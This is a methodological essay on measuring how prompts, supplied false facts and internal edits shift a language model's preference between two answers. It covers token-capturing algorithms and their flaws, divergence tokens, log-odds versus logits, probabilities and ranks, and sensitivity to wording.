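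More recent models show a similar effect for whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested 26 models from seven families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. It measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rose when that sentence appeared before the question. The log-probability rose even for false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The effect was smaller in larger models, so a correction measured on a small model may be too large for a bigger one.

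The result for false statements doesn't show whether the model copied the claim about Tokyo or accepted it, because accepting the claim would also make the sentence more probable. The random words in the experiment by Niu and colleagues are better evidence for copying, since "Promotion" isn't a claim that the model could accept as an answer to a question about mangoes.

A mention-only control for the crossed design replaces the false statement with an irrelevant sentence that contains the contextual answer's word, such as "The hotel serves an English breakfast." The word should have the same capitalization and preceding space as in the false statement, so that it forms the same token, and should be about as far from the question.

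Suppose this sentence gives log-odds of −5.5 with the neutral instruction, compared with −7.0 for a sentence that mentions neither answer. The mention then added 1.5 nats. The false fact added 5.0, which is 3.5 nats more than the mention alone. This difference is only an estimate of the false statement's own effect, because the amount of copying may differ between sentences. "The official language of Belize is English" is a stricter comparison because it has the same form as the false statement but makes no claim about France.

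The control belongs in all three instruction conditions, because an instruction to use the text might increase copying from any text, including a sentence about breakfast. If the instruction raises the log-odds by 0.3 nats after the breakfast sentence (from −5.5 to −5.2) and by 1.5 nats after the false fact (from −2.0 to −0.5), then 1.2 of the 1.5 nats depend on what the fact states.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a multi-step question whose contextual answer doesn't appear in the prompt. In the example about the prime minister's spouse, the prompt names Rishi Sunak but not Akshata Murthy, so the model can't copy the answer. "Sunak" could still make "Murthy" more probable by association, and the test works only if the model already knows whom Sunak married.

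## Finding the first token where the two answers differ

After choosing the answers and prompts, an experimenter has to find the first token in the reply where the two answers differ. This is easy to do by eye for "French" and "English", but an experiment with thousands of questions needs a program. Several of the studies already described use versions of the same algorithm, Knowledge Token Capturing, which searches the model's reply for pieces of the two answers.

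Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the algorithm in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* while testing methods that help a model state more accurately what it has learned. They suspected that these methods would also make a model rely less on text in the prompt. With three worked examples in the prompt, a small version of Llama 2 (2023) gave answers that matched the false facts it was given 68.5% of the time, and a method called TruthX cut this to 26.7%. They used the algorithm to examine the probabilities behind such drops and found that every method they tried lowered the average probability of the contextual answer's token and raised that of the parametric answer's token.

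### The search, step by step

In their example the contextual answer is "United States", the parametric answer is "United Kingdom", and the reply begins with "Answer:". The program receives both answers as strings of letters, along with the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at each position of the reply. In the most recent version, which Bi and colleagues printed in *PromptCD*, it works as follows:

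1. Start with no score stored for either answer.
2. Find the text that the two answers share, here "United".
3. Move to the next position in the reply. If the top-ranked token there is part of neither answer, skip the position. The program passes over "Answer" and the colon in this way.
4. Otherwise, go down the vocabulary from the most probable token to the least. If a piece of the shared text turns up before the program has stored any score, skip the position. This takes the program past "United".
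5. Store the score of the first token that is part of the contextual answer and the score of the first token that is part of the parametric answer.

If the reply is "Answer: United Kingdom", "Kingdom" ranks first at the fourth position, and the program stores its score for the parametric answer. The program then goes down the list to "States", which the model scored but didn't write, and stores that score for the contextual answer. Both scores come from the same position, so their difference gives the log-odds.

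The four published versions differ in ways that affect the result:

| Version | Answers it searches for | Order of the vocabulary | Checks the top token (step 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (2024) | both | not given in the code | no |
| *Context-DPO* (December 2024) | contextual only | most probable first | no |
| *Parameters vs. Context* (March 2025) | both | most probable first | yes |
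| *PromptCD* (February 2026) | both | most probable first | yes |

Without step 3, the program has no rule for skipping "Answer". It goes down the ranked vocabulary at that position until it meets a token that is part of an answer. If it meets "United" first, it moves on, as intended, but if it meets "Kingdom" first, it stores scores from a position where the model was writing "Answer".

The code in *Context-DPO* still looks for shared text, but it has only one answer to examine. Taken literally, it would compare that answer with itself, find that all the text is shared, skip every position and store nothing. If it instead treats the shared text as empty, it stores the score of "United", which the accompanying explanation calls redundant. The printed code is probably an imperfect copy of what Bi and colleagues ran. Their prompt also contained worked examples with a bare answer after "A:",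 so most replies probably began with the answer, leaving nothing to skip.

The code in *PromptCD* is correct, but its example is wrong. Bi and colleagues define the captured tokens as those at the first position where the two answers differ, and give "States" and "France" as an example. The text supplied in that example claims that Paris is the capital of the United States, so the answers are "United States" and "France", which already differ at "United". The algorithm should therefore store "United" and "France".

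Following the illustration could give a badly wrong result, because "States" almost always follows "United". Suppose "France" has a probability of 85%, "United" has 10%, and "States" has 95% once "United" is in place. The log-odds of the contextual answer over the parametric one are ln(0.10/0.85), or −2.14 nats. Comparing "States" with "France" instead gives ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.11 nats, which would make a strong preference for "France" look like a near tie.

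### Where matching letters goes wrong

The algorithm checks whether a token belongs to an answer by comparing letters, so short words can match by accident. Suppose the reply is "The official language of France is French", the parametric answer is "French", and the contextual answer is "English". The letters of "is" occur inside "English", so if the program ignores the space before each token, "is" passes the check in step 3. The program then stores the probability of "is", perhaps 95%, as the probability of "English". For "French", it stores the probability of the highest-ranked fragment of that word at the same position, which is usually tiny. The measurement therefore shows an overwhelming preference for "English" even though the model answered "French".

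*Parameters vs. Context* lists "is" and "in" among the generic words that the algorithm should skip. This works for the paper's example, where the answers are "England" and "France", but it could cause problems for answers such as "Spain" and "China", which both contain "in".

Keeping the spaces causes the opposite problem, because the program misses the answer itself. The token " English" starts with a space, so it is not part of the string "English". The program would still find " Kingdom" in "United Kingdom", which has a space before its second word, so it would treat the first word of an answer differently from later ones.

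The protection against shared text also stops working once the program has stored its first score. Suppose it has just stored the score for "States" and is looking for the parametric answer. If "United" or the single letter "d" ranks above "Kingdom", the program stores that token's score instead, since both are part of "United Kingdom". The score for a losing answer therefore can't fall below that of its most probable fragment, even if the real token is far less probable. In the case table in *PromptCD*, the token for "Bulgaria" ranked 186th before the prompt changed. The table doesn't identify that token, and at such a low rank it could easily have been a stray letter that came ahead of the real beginning of the word.

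A stricter program would accept a token only if it forms the beginning of the answer, or of what remains after the shared part. The text of *Parameters vs. Context* describes roughly this rule, with "Eng-" and "Fran-" as acceptable beginnings of "England" and "France", but its code accepts any part of an answer. The stricter rule would exclude "is", but it would still accept "E", which begins many words, and "Eng", which could also begin "English".

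The misspelt label "Egnlish" in *PromptCD* was probably only a printing error. A search for the misspelt word could have found only fragments such as "E" or "lish", which would rarely rank first, but the table lists the parametric token in that row at rank 1 before the prompt changed.

Some replies contain neither answer, including more than half of Qwen2.5-7B's replies on MQuAKE. The program should store no score for these replies. If an instruction to use the text leads the model to give either of the two answers more often, the averages with and without the instruction will cover different sets of questions. The experimenter should report how many questions produced a score in each condition and compare only the questions that produced a score in every condition.

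### Adding up the spellings

Even an exact match can miss part of an answer's probability, because "French" and "french", each with or without a leading space, can all be separate tokens. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models short stories about chance events, such as drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and compared the probabilities of "blue" and "red" as the next word with the true odds. They added together the probabilities of each word's variants, which for "red" were "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space.

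Applied to two competing answers, the log-odds become

$$L = \ln\frac{\sum_{s \in V_A} p_s}{\sum_{s \in V_B} p_s}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the sets of tokens that spell answers A and B. Some invented probabilities show what can happen without the sums. Here a change in the prompt leads the model to use more lower-case letters, but the total for each language stays the same:

| | "French" | "french" | "English" | "english" | Log-odds, capitalized tokens only | Log-odds, all spellings |
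|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| After | 30% | 30% | 4% | 16% | 2.01 | 1.10 |

Tracking only the capitalized tokens would show a shift of 0.91 nats toward "French", when the model has only changed its use of capitals.

Lovering and colleagues call the approach imperfect because many grammatical continuations of a sentence begin with another word. They therefore also checked the total probability of the listed options, which equals pair mass when there are two. They regard a total of about 0.30 as too low to interpret and one above 0.75 as high enough to begin interpreting. On the marble stories, the total for Llama 3.1 8B (2024) was 0.38 before it was trained as a chat assistant, so most of its probability was on other continuations, even after the sums. The total was 0.80 for the chat version, which also received instructions about the task.

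The list should include the same spelling variants for both answers. If it has four spellings of "English" and only one of "French", the sums will be biased toward "English" from the start. Each entry should also be a complete word. When "french" splits into "f" and "rench", adding the probability of "f" would also count every other word that begins with that token.

Abbreviations and synonyms are harder to include. "UK" and "Britain" name the same country as "United Kingdom", but they differ from "United States" at the first token, whereas "United Kingdom" differs from it at the second. Putting all three names on one scale requires the probabilities of whole answers.

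### Comparing tokens and supplying the shared part

A simpler method avoids the search. The experimenter knows both answers before the model writes either one, so a program can split each answer into tokens, compare the two lists from the left, and stop at the first difference.

The program should split each answer into tokens together with the words before it. For example, it would split all of "The answer is United States" as a single piece of text, and do the same with "The answer is United Kingdom". "United" then keeps its leading space and becomes the token the model would normally write. The words before the answer should not end in a space, because the tokenizer may turn that space into a separate token, and the model would then be continuing from an unusual split.

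The tokens that both lists share from the start are their longest common prefix. Here they are the tokens of "The answer is United". The experimenter supplies them in every prompting condition, directly after the marker that opens the model's turn, as though the model had already written them. Identical answer text supplied in this way is a fixed prefix. The model then computes its next-token probabilities once per condition, and the program reads the values for "States" and "Kingdom". Writing $x_c$ for the prompt in condition $c$, $h$ for the fixed prefix, and $a$ and $b$ for the two divergence tokens, the log-odds in that condition are

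$$L_c = \ln\frac{P(a \mid x_c, h)}{P(b \mid x_c, h)}$$

and the shift between two conditions is $L_2 - L_1$. Only $x_c$ changes. The program looks up the same two vocabulary entries every time, so "is" can't be mistaken for "English".

One answer may be the beginning of the other, as "Guinea" is of "Guinea-Bissau". The common prefix then contains the whole shorter answer, so the comparison is between the hyphen and whatever would end the reply, such as a full stop. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) had a similar problem with numbers, since "1" could be a complete answer or the beginning of "17". They counted a number as an answer only when something other than a digit followed it.

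The wording of the prefix can also favour an answer. "It is the" suits "United States" better than "France", and "The fruit is an" suits "apple" better than "pear". Huang and Liu used the prefix "The number is" in some experiments and kept the model's own opening words in others. They warn that changing the prefix can change the result, and where they had generated answers, they compared the scores with them. Repeating a measurement with two or three prefixes would show how much the result depends on the prefix.

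A fixed prefix may also be text that the model might not have generated itself. Suppose a model gives "Canada" a probability of 95% and "United" 2%. Once the experimenter supplies "United", nearly all the probability goes to "States" and "Kingdom", so the pair mass is high. The program should therefore also record the probability of the shared answer tokens in each condition. If that probability is very low, the log-odds compare two answers that the model would seldom give.

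### Why the preceding words have to match

The capturing algorithm reads scores from the reply the model generates, which varies with the prompt. Given only the question, a model might begin "The official language of France is", but when instructed to follow the text, it might begin "According to the passage, the official language is". The phrase "According to the passage" probably makes "English" more likely by itself, so comparing scores at the next token mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the model's own opening.

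Bi and colleagues account for this problem in *PromptCD*'s decoding method, which chooses each token by subtracting scores under the negative prompt from those under the positive one, and then adds that token to both replies. They explain that without this synchronization the two replies would soon diverge in meaning and the subtraction would become meaningless. *Parameters vs. Context* takes a similar precaution. To estimate what the model would write without the supplied text, its decoding method gives the model the question and the reply so far, which was generated with the text.

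The same reasoning applies to measuring a shift, which also subtracts scores obtained under different prompts. But the capturing algorithm, as printed in both papers, takes a generated reply as input and has no step for matching the words before the answer. This makes no difference where the replies contained only the answer, but for longer replies it could increase or decrease the measured shift.

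An instruction may work partly by changing how the model begins its reply. Users see that part of the effect, but a fixed prefix removes it, which is a reason to let the model write its replies freely. The log-odds after a fixed prefix measure how the prompt affects the choice of answer when the reply so far is the same, and this effect may be smaller or larger than the change users see. An experimenter interested in both can measure the log-odds with a fixed prefix and count the answers in freely generated replies. A fixed prefix is harder to justify when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, since the prefix would replace or cut off that reasoning.

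### An answer that changed at its second token

Huang and Liu's experiments show why the divergence token may have to come after the first token of the answer. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to choose a whole number between 1 and 30. Every number in the range is a valid answer, so a preference for one can't reflect a difference in correctness. The model writes "17" as "1" followed by "7", and "15" as "1" followed by "5". The divergence tokens are therefore "7" and "5", and the fixed prefix has to include the "1".

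Huang and Liu changed the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. They raised the value of a single neuron, one of the many numbers that a layer of the model computes at each position, from about −9.86 to −8.04. They made this edit at the last position before the answer and stopped it before the model processed the "1". The answer changed from 17 to 15. The model wrote "1" first in both cases, so comparing only the first written tokens would have shown no change. After the "1", the log-odds of "7" over "5" were 0.390 nats without the edit and −0.030 with it.

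The edit could affect the second digit because a model stores internal results from earlier positions and uses them to compute later tokens. When Huang and Liu replaced all the affected stored results with those from the other run, the next-token probabilities and the answer changed to match that run. The text before the second digit was identical in both runs, so any difference had to come from these stored results.

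They also varied the strength of the edit. The model answered 17 at every strength they tested up to 0.875 times the original, and 15 at the original strength and above. Interpolating between these measurements suggests that the two numbers tie at about 0.93. The log-odds fell gradually throughout, although the answer changed all at once. A control edit to another neuron, with an immediate effect of matched size on the model's internal state, left the answer at 17 at every strength.

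The direction of the shift depended on which number was compared with 17. The edit lowered the probability of 17 among the thirty numbers from 59.6% to 49.2% and raised that of 15 from 40.4% to 50.7%. But the log-odds of 17 over 23 rose by 0.40 nats, because the probability of 23 fell by a larger proportion. Someone tracking only 17 and 23 would have reported a shift toward 17, even though the model stopped choosing it.

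The change of answer comes from one prompt, "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30].", which Huang and Liu selected after seeing that the answer changed. They measured 199 conditions across eighteen prompts, and the edit changed the most probable number in only one condition. In the selected prompt, the gap between 17 and 15 was 0.39 nats before the edit. The median gap across all eighteen prompts was 19.8 nats, or odds of nearly 400 million to one, and the smallest gap in the other seventeen was 3.0 nats. The edit moved the log-odds of 17 over 15 in the same direction in all eighteen prompts, but by an average of only 0.28 nats, far too little to change the answer in the other seventeen.

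Further tests on new wordings gave similar shifts and no change of answer:

| Prompt | Log-odds of "7" over "5" before | After | Shift | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected prompt | 0.390 | −0.030 | −0.420 | 17 to 15 |
| Selected prompt, edit 5% stronger | 0.390 | −0.051 | −0.441 | 17 to 15 |
| "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive.", edit 5% stronger | 10.931 | 10.571 | −0.360 | stays 17 |
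| Later test prompt | 5.853 | 5.437 | −0.416 | stays 17 |

Only one of the twelve new wordings, shown in the last row, met the conditions for the test, which included an unedited answer of 17. Eight of the others produced a different number, and three reached the length limit without completing a choice.

Within each row, the words before the second digit are the same with and without the edit, so the shift measures the effect of the edit alone. Differences between rows are harder to interpret because the model introduced its answer in its own words for each prompt. Huang and Liu note that the wording of the request and these opening words changed together. The starting log-odds of 0.390 and 10.931 may therefore differ because of the request, the opening words or both.

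## Turning logits and ranks into a measure of preference

Once a program has found the two divergence tokens, it can read the logit, probability and rank of each and calculate the log-odds between them. The same change can look very different depending on the measure. The case table in *PromptCD* lists logits and ranks before and after a change of prompt, which allows a comparison. The model, Llama-2-7B-chat, dates from 2023, so this section uses its numbers only to illustrate the arithmetic. The new prompts may also have combined a false fact with an instruction to follow it, so each shift is the effect of the whole prompt change, not necessarily of the false fact alone.

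### Three answers that stayed the same

In three of the six rows, the parametric answer ranked first both before and after the change:

| Parametric / contextual answer | Logits before | Logits after | Rank of contextual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French / English | 19.266 / 12.211 | 17.578 / 17.062 | 4th to 2nd |
| Spanish / Arabic | 19.438 / 17.435 | 19.435 / 18.141 | 11th to 2nd |
| Europe / Australia | 27.391 / 13.734 | 22.730 / 18.094 | 12th to 3rd |

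Subtracting one logit from the other gives the log-odds, assuming that both come from the same position in the reply. For "French" over "English" they are 19.266 − 12.211 = 7.055 nats before the change and 17.578 − 17.062 = 0.516 nats after it. The shift toward "English" is therefore 6.539 nats, which multiplies its odds by about 690. For comparison, *Forbidden Facts* reports that forbidding Llama 2 chat models to say the correct answer cut that answer's odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, or 6.9 nats. (Those odds compare the answer with every other token instead of one rival.)

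The same subtraction for the other two rows, with the two-way shares added, gives:

| | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Shift | Contextual share before | Contextual share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French / English | 7.055 | 0.516 | 6.539 | 0.09% | 37% |
| Spanish / Arabic | 2.003 | 1.294 | 0.709 | 12% | 22% |
| Europe / Australia | 13.657 | 4.636 | 9.021 | 0.0001% | 0.96% |

"Australia" gained the most in log-odds but the least in percentage points. Its odds against "Europe" went from about 1 in 850,000 to about 1 in 100, so someone sampling replies would still rarely see "Australia". In another row of the table, a smaller shift of 8.073 nats changed the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", because "Europe" had started with a lead of only 7.386 nats.

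Bi and colleagues call the remaining gap of 0.516 nats between "French" and "English" a "minor gap" in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* and a "distinct margin" in *PromptCD*. It corresponds to odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favor of "French". Greedy decoding would never produce "English", but sampling at temperature 1 would produce it in more than a third of the draws that gave either token. Whether 0.516 nats is small also depends on how much a harmless rewording of the prompt changes the log-odds.

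Both papers generalize that prompts fail in such cases because an "extremely small gap" remains. This explanation fits "French" and "English", but not "Europe" and "Australia", where "Europe" still led by about 103 to 1.

### Why raw logits can't be compared across prompts

A logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits at the same position. After the change, the logits of the three contextual answers were 18.141 for "Arabic", 18.094 for "Australia" and 17.062 for "English". "English" had the lowest logit of the three but came closest to ranking first. In another row, "United" ranked first with a logit of 16.641, lower than that of "Australia", which ranked third in its own row.

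A token's logit can even rise while its probability falls. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln S$$

where $S$ is again the sum in the denominator. The probability rises only if the token's logit rises by more than $\ln S$ does. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "French", "English" and "Spanish", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. If a new prompt raises "French" to 3 and "English" to 4, the logit of "French" has gone up by 1, but $\ln S$ has gone up by 1.92, from 2.41 to 4.33. The probability of "French" drops from 66.5% to 26.5%.

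This also makes average logits hard to interpret. Suppose that adding a sentence to a hundred prompts raises every logit in the vocabulary by 2. The average logit of the contextual answers rises by 2, and a histogram of those logits moves to the right, although no probability has changed. Bi and colleagues relied on plots of this kind when they concluded that mainly the contextual answer had moved. The plots support a shift of one answer relative to the other, because a constant added to both would cancel, but they can't show which one moved. In the French row, "English" rose by 4.851 and "French" fell by 1.688. If those changes include a drop of 1.688 shared by every logit, then "French" stayed still relative to that baseline and "English" rose by 6.539.

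Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem because it subtracts one answer's logit from the other's within each prompt before averaging. Separate histograms for the two answers also don't show which logits belong to the same question. Two questions with gaps of 0.1 and 9.9 nats have the same average gap as two questions with gaps of 5, but only the first pair includes a near tie.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call raw logits "somewhat unprincipled" because their baseline is arbitrary, but find that they tend to work in practice, especially if one first subtracts the average logit. Activation patching copies internal values from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another to find out which parts of the model affect the answer. For the same kind of research, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logits can reveal a part of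 the model that pushes an answer below the average token. Probabilities hide this because the softmax gives both tokens values near zero. Log-odds also reveal this, and they don't depend on the baseline.

An experimenter who has only the probabilities can still calculate log-odds, because the softmax denominator cancels. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same cancellation in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* to measure how far the most probable token is ahead of the twentieth.

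### Where probabilities hide a change and where they exaggerate one

Probabilities have a fixed scale, which makes it possible to compare different prompts and even different models. Their uneven response to changes in the scores follows a simple formula. If $s$ is the two-way share of an answer, a small change $dL$ in its log-odds changes the share by

$$ds = s(1-s)\,dL$$

Near 50%, the probability changes by about 25 percentage points per nat. Near 1%, it changes by about 1 point per nat, and near 0.1%, by about 0.1 points.

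In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two products labelled "A" and "B", and later revised the paper to cover newer models. When Mohammadi inserted blank lines into a question about flights, Gemma 4 31B's log-odds varied over a range of 5.19 nats, but the probability of "A" stayed close to zero, so percentages would have hidden nearly all of the variation.

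The choice of scale can affect a study's main finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined where GPT-2 XL, an older model, retrieves a fact about the subject of a sentence. It measured how strongly the effect of patching was concentrated at the subject's last token, and expressed this as a ratio. In one version of the experiment, the ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. In another, it was above 1 using probability (1.74) but below 1 using logit difference (0.77).

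Heimersheim and Nanda argue that log-odds are the more natural unit because a model's internal parts add their contributions together before the softmax. A part can easily add 1 nat to the log-odds, but the number of percentage points it adds depends on what the other parts have already contributed. This supports using log-odds to explain a model's output, but percentages are a better guide to what users will notice. The Europe and Australia row needs both scales because 9.021 nats would sound decisive without the 0.96% beside it.

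### How rank misleads, and what it adds

"Arabic" rose from 11th to 2nd place on a shift of 0.709 nats, while "English" rose only from 4th to 2nd on a shift of 6.539 nats, more than nine times as large. Someone who looked only at the ranks would conclude that the supplied text had a much greater effect on "Arabic".

The difference comes from how closely other tokens are packed between the two answers. Before the change, nine tokens lay in the 2.003 nats between "Spanish" and "Arabic", so the gap between neighboring ranks averaged 0.2 nats. Only two tokens lay between "French" and "English", where each rank corresponded to about 2.4 nats. "Arabic" therefore needed only a small rise to pass many tokens. Its logit rose by 0.706 nats, so if the other nine tokens kept their logits, all of them must have been within that distance of "Arabic". Some of them may also have dropped.

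The rank of the leading answer is even less informative. "French", "Spanish" and "Europe" all stayed in first place while their leads shrank by 6.539, 0.709 and 9.021 nats.

Heimersheim and Nanda show the same behaviour in GPT-2 medium, another old model, as it completes a sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. As they patched successive layers, the rank of the correct answer jumped at about layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last tokens ranked above it, but did not respond to other changes in that logit. They warn that such a measure can attribute the whole effect to whichever contribution crossed a threshold, even when many others mattered as much.

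Still, rank describes something that log-odds leave out, since greedy decoding and some sampling methods select tokens by rank. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore used rank as one of the features for predicting whether a model's answer was correct, calling it a "more direct proxy" for what a decoding algorithm is likely to write. They converted the internal values at each layer into a ranking of the vocabulary and recorded the rank of the token the model eventually wrote. They also recorded measures based on probability, such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A classifier using all these features predicted correctness on trivia questions with 73% to 78% accuracy across six models, all from 2024 or earlier. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored between 57% and 74%.

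These results don't show how much rank contributed by itself. Entropy and cross-entropy from the last layer were the most important features in every model, and both use the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the written token always ranks 1st at the last layer, so its rank can carry information only at earlier layers.

Rank also provides a check on log-odds. A new prompt can make a model less certain in general and bring all its logits closer together. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such indiscriminate damage can look like a specific effect when one measures only a logit difference. Halving every logit difference in the Europe and Australia row, for example, would cut the lead from 13.657 to 6.829 nats with no special boost for "Australia". But it would leave the order of the tokens unchanged. "Australia" rose from 12th to 3rd, so a uniform flattening can't be the whole explanation.

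### What to report for each prompt

The measures respond differently to simple changes. This table follows an answer that starts in 1st place:

| Change | Its logit | Its probability | Log-odds over the rival answer | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every logit rises by 2 | rises by 2 | same | same | same |
| A third token rises past both answers | same | falls | same | falls |
| Every logit is halved | halves | falls | halve | same |

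Log-odds are the best single measure of a shift between two answers, because neither of the first two changes affects them. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, though they advise calculating several measures.

The log-odds should appear together with both probabilities and the pair mass, as three invented conditions show:

| Condition | "French" | "English" | Log-odds of "French" | Pair mass |
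|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 90% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 0.69 | 3% |
| 3 | 60% | 3% | 3.00 | 63% |

The log-odds stay the same from condition 1 to condition 2, but the model has almost stopped giving either answer. It might now begin with "The" or decline to answer. The log-odds shift by 2.30 nats toward "French" from condition 1 to condition 3, but "French" is no more probable than before, because the probability "English" lost went to some third token. Reporting only the log-odds would make the first change look like no change and the second look like growing support for "French".

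Readers can calculate the other columns from the two probabilities if the report gives enough digits. They can't do this from an entry of "0.00%", so it is better to print the log-probability for rare tokens.

Xu and colleagues put the combined probability on a log-odds scale as well. If $M$ is the pair mass, their utility measure is

$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M}$$

which is 2.20 for a pair mass of 90% and −3.48 for 3%. They apply it to complete texts, however, and two particular restaurant reviews will have a tiny combined probability even when the model writes perfectly good reviews. Pair mass is easier to interpret at a single token, where there are fewer reasonable alternatives.

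A high average pair mass can conceal individual failures. Mohammadi recorded it, under the name "coverage", for 48 product questions that asked for a single letter:

| Model | Lowest pair mass | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Muse Glimmer | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.7% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.4% | over 99.9% |

For at least one question, Gemma 4 12B put nearly 95% of its probability on tokens other than "A" and "B", far more than its median. Mohammadi notes that the log-odds remain well defined in such a case. They describe how the model would choose if it could write only those two letters. He checked this by restricting the models to those letters, which left the log-odds practically unchanged in three of them and moved them by at most 0.31 nats in Qwen. But an experimenter who wants to know what the model would normally write should flag or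 set aside questions where "A" and "B" together get little probability, using a cutoff chosen in advance.

The *PromptCD* table doesn't give pair mass, and one can't calculate it from two logits because $S$ is missing. In the Spanish and Arabic row, though, the ranks set an upper limit. Before the change, "Arabic" had $e^{-2.003}$, or 13.5%, of the probability of "Spanish". The nine tokens ranked between them were each at least as probable as "Arabic". Writing $p$ for the probability of "Spanish", the eleven tokens together have at least

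$$p + 10 \times 0.135p = 2.35p$$

This total can't exceed 1, so "Spanish" had a probability of at most 43%, "Arabic" at most 5.7%, and the pair at most 48%. More than half of the probability was therefore on other tokens, although some of these may have been other spellings of the same two answers. The two-way share of 12% for "Arabic" is more than double its highest possible probability.

### From the divergence token to the whole answer

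The log-odds at the divergence token compare two next tokens, which may be only parts of the answers. To compare the complete answers, we use the chain rule of probability: we multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

Suppose answers $A$ and $B$ share the opening $h$, differ at the tokens $a$ and $b$, and finish with the remaining texts $r_A$ and $r_B$. For a given prompt,

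$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\frac{P(h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(r_A \mid h,a)}{P(h)\,P(b \mid h)\,P(r_B \mid h,b)} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid h)}{P(b \mid h)} + \ln\frac{P(r_A \mid h,a)}{P(r_B \mid h,b)}$$

The terms for the answers' shared opening cancel. The first term on the right is the log-odds at the divergence token, so the two measures differ only by the second term, which depends on how predictable the rest of each answer is.

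In this invented example, the question is where a scientist studied, and the model gives "Harvard" a probability of 90%. The experimenter is comparing two other universities:

| | University of California, Berkeley | University of Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening, "University of" | 4% | 4% |
| Divergence token | "California", 60% | "Chicago", 30% |
| Rest of the answer | ", Berkeley" and a full stop, 30% | a full stop, 95% |
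| Whole answer | 0.72% | 1.14% |

At the divergence token, "California" leads "Chicago" by ln(60/30), or 0.69 nats, and the pair mass is 90%. But "California" can also lead to Los Angeles or San Diego, so the complete answer "University of California, Berkeley" is less probable than "University of Chicago", with log-odds of −0.46. The two complete answers together have a probability of only 1.86%, because the model seldom begins with "University of".

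A prompt could raise the probability of the shared opening from 4% to 40% and leave the other rows unchanged. Each complete answer would then be ten times as probable, but the change would show only in the probability of the shared opening, not in either version of the log-odds.

The prompt could also change the probability of only the end of an answer. If the supplied text mentions Berkeley, the probability of ", Berkeley" after "California" might rise from 30% to 90%. The log-odds between the complete answers would shift by ln 3, or 1.10 nats, enough to put Berkeley ahead, but the log-odds at the divergence token would stay at 0.69. This could easily happen in experiments on conflicting facts, because the supplied text often contains the full contextual answer.

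There is little published evidence on how often the two measures disagree. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studies how further training on false statements changes a model's answers, used log-odds between complete answers for its main results and the first token for its analysis of individual layers. It reports that the two agreed for its few multi-token answers. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens tends to put longer answers at a disadvantage, although the paper claims that it makes answers of different lengths comparable. This disadvantage cancels when one subtracts the log-odds under one prompt from those under another, unless the prompt changes how predictable the later tokens are.

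Those later tokens are often very predictable when they only finish a word. Zhou and colleagues studied five models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families and found that, on average, the models predicted the later pieces of a word with more certainty than the first. They suggest that the first piece helps select the word and the others complete its spelling. For a single word split into several tokens, the log-odds at the divergence token should therefore usually be close to those of the whole answer. This approximation is less reliable for names of several words, because a later word can still determine which person or place the answer refers to.

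For such names, an experimenter can have the model score each complete answer, including the token that ends it. Liu and colleagues do this only for the correct answer. They add up its log-probabilities with and without a supplied passage and take the difference, which shows whether the passage made the answer more probable. Comparing that answer with a particular rival requires the same calculation for the rival, since the passage may have made both more probable.

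## Telling a real shift from sensitivity to wording

A model's log-odds can shift because a prompt contains a new fact or instruction, but also because someone reworded a sentence or added a blank line. Comparing two prompts shows only the combined effect of these changes. Before attributing a shift to the new fact or instruction, an experimenter needs to know how far the log-odds move after edits that should make no difference.

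Mohammadi measured such movements in his study of product choices. Some market researchers use language models in place of shoppers, and he wanted to know how much of each choice depended on the products and how much on the wording. He tested four models with public weights, Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. He read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of sampling replies, so none of the movement comes from random sampling.

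### Blank lines and invisible characters

In the study's main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. Gemma 4 12B gave "A" a probability of 0.915, which fell to 0.593 when five blank lines were added after the question. "A" was still the more likely answer, so recording only the final answer would miss the drop in log-odds from 2.38 to 0.38 (2.0 nats). When Mohammadi tried every number of extra line breaks up to 200, the probability of "A" ranged from 0.469 to 0.967, and "B" became the more likely answer at some counts.

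Gemma 4 31B, whose log-odds varied over 5.19 nats in the same test, never gave "A" a probability above one in a thousand.

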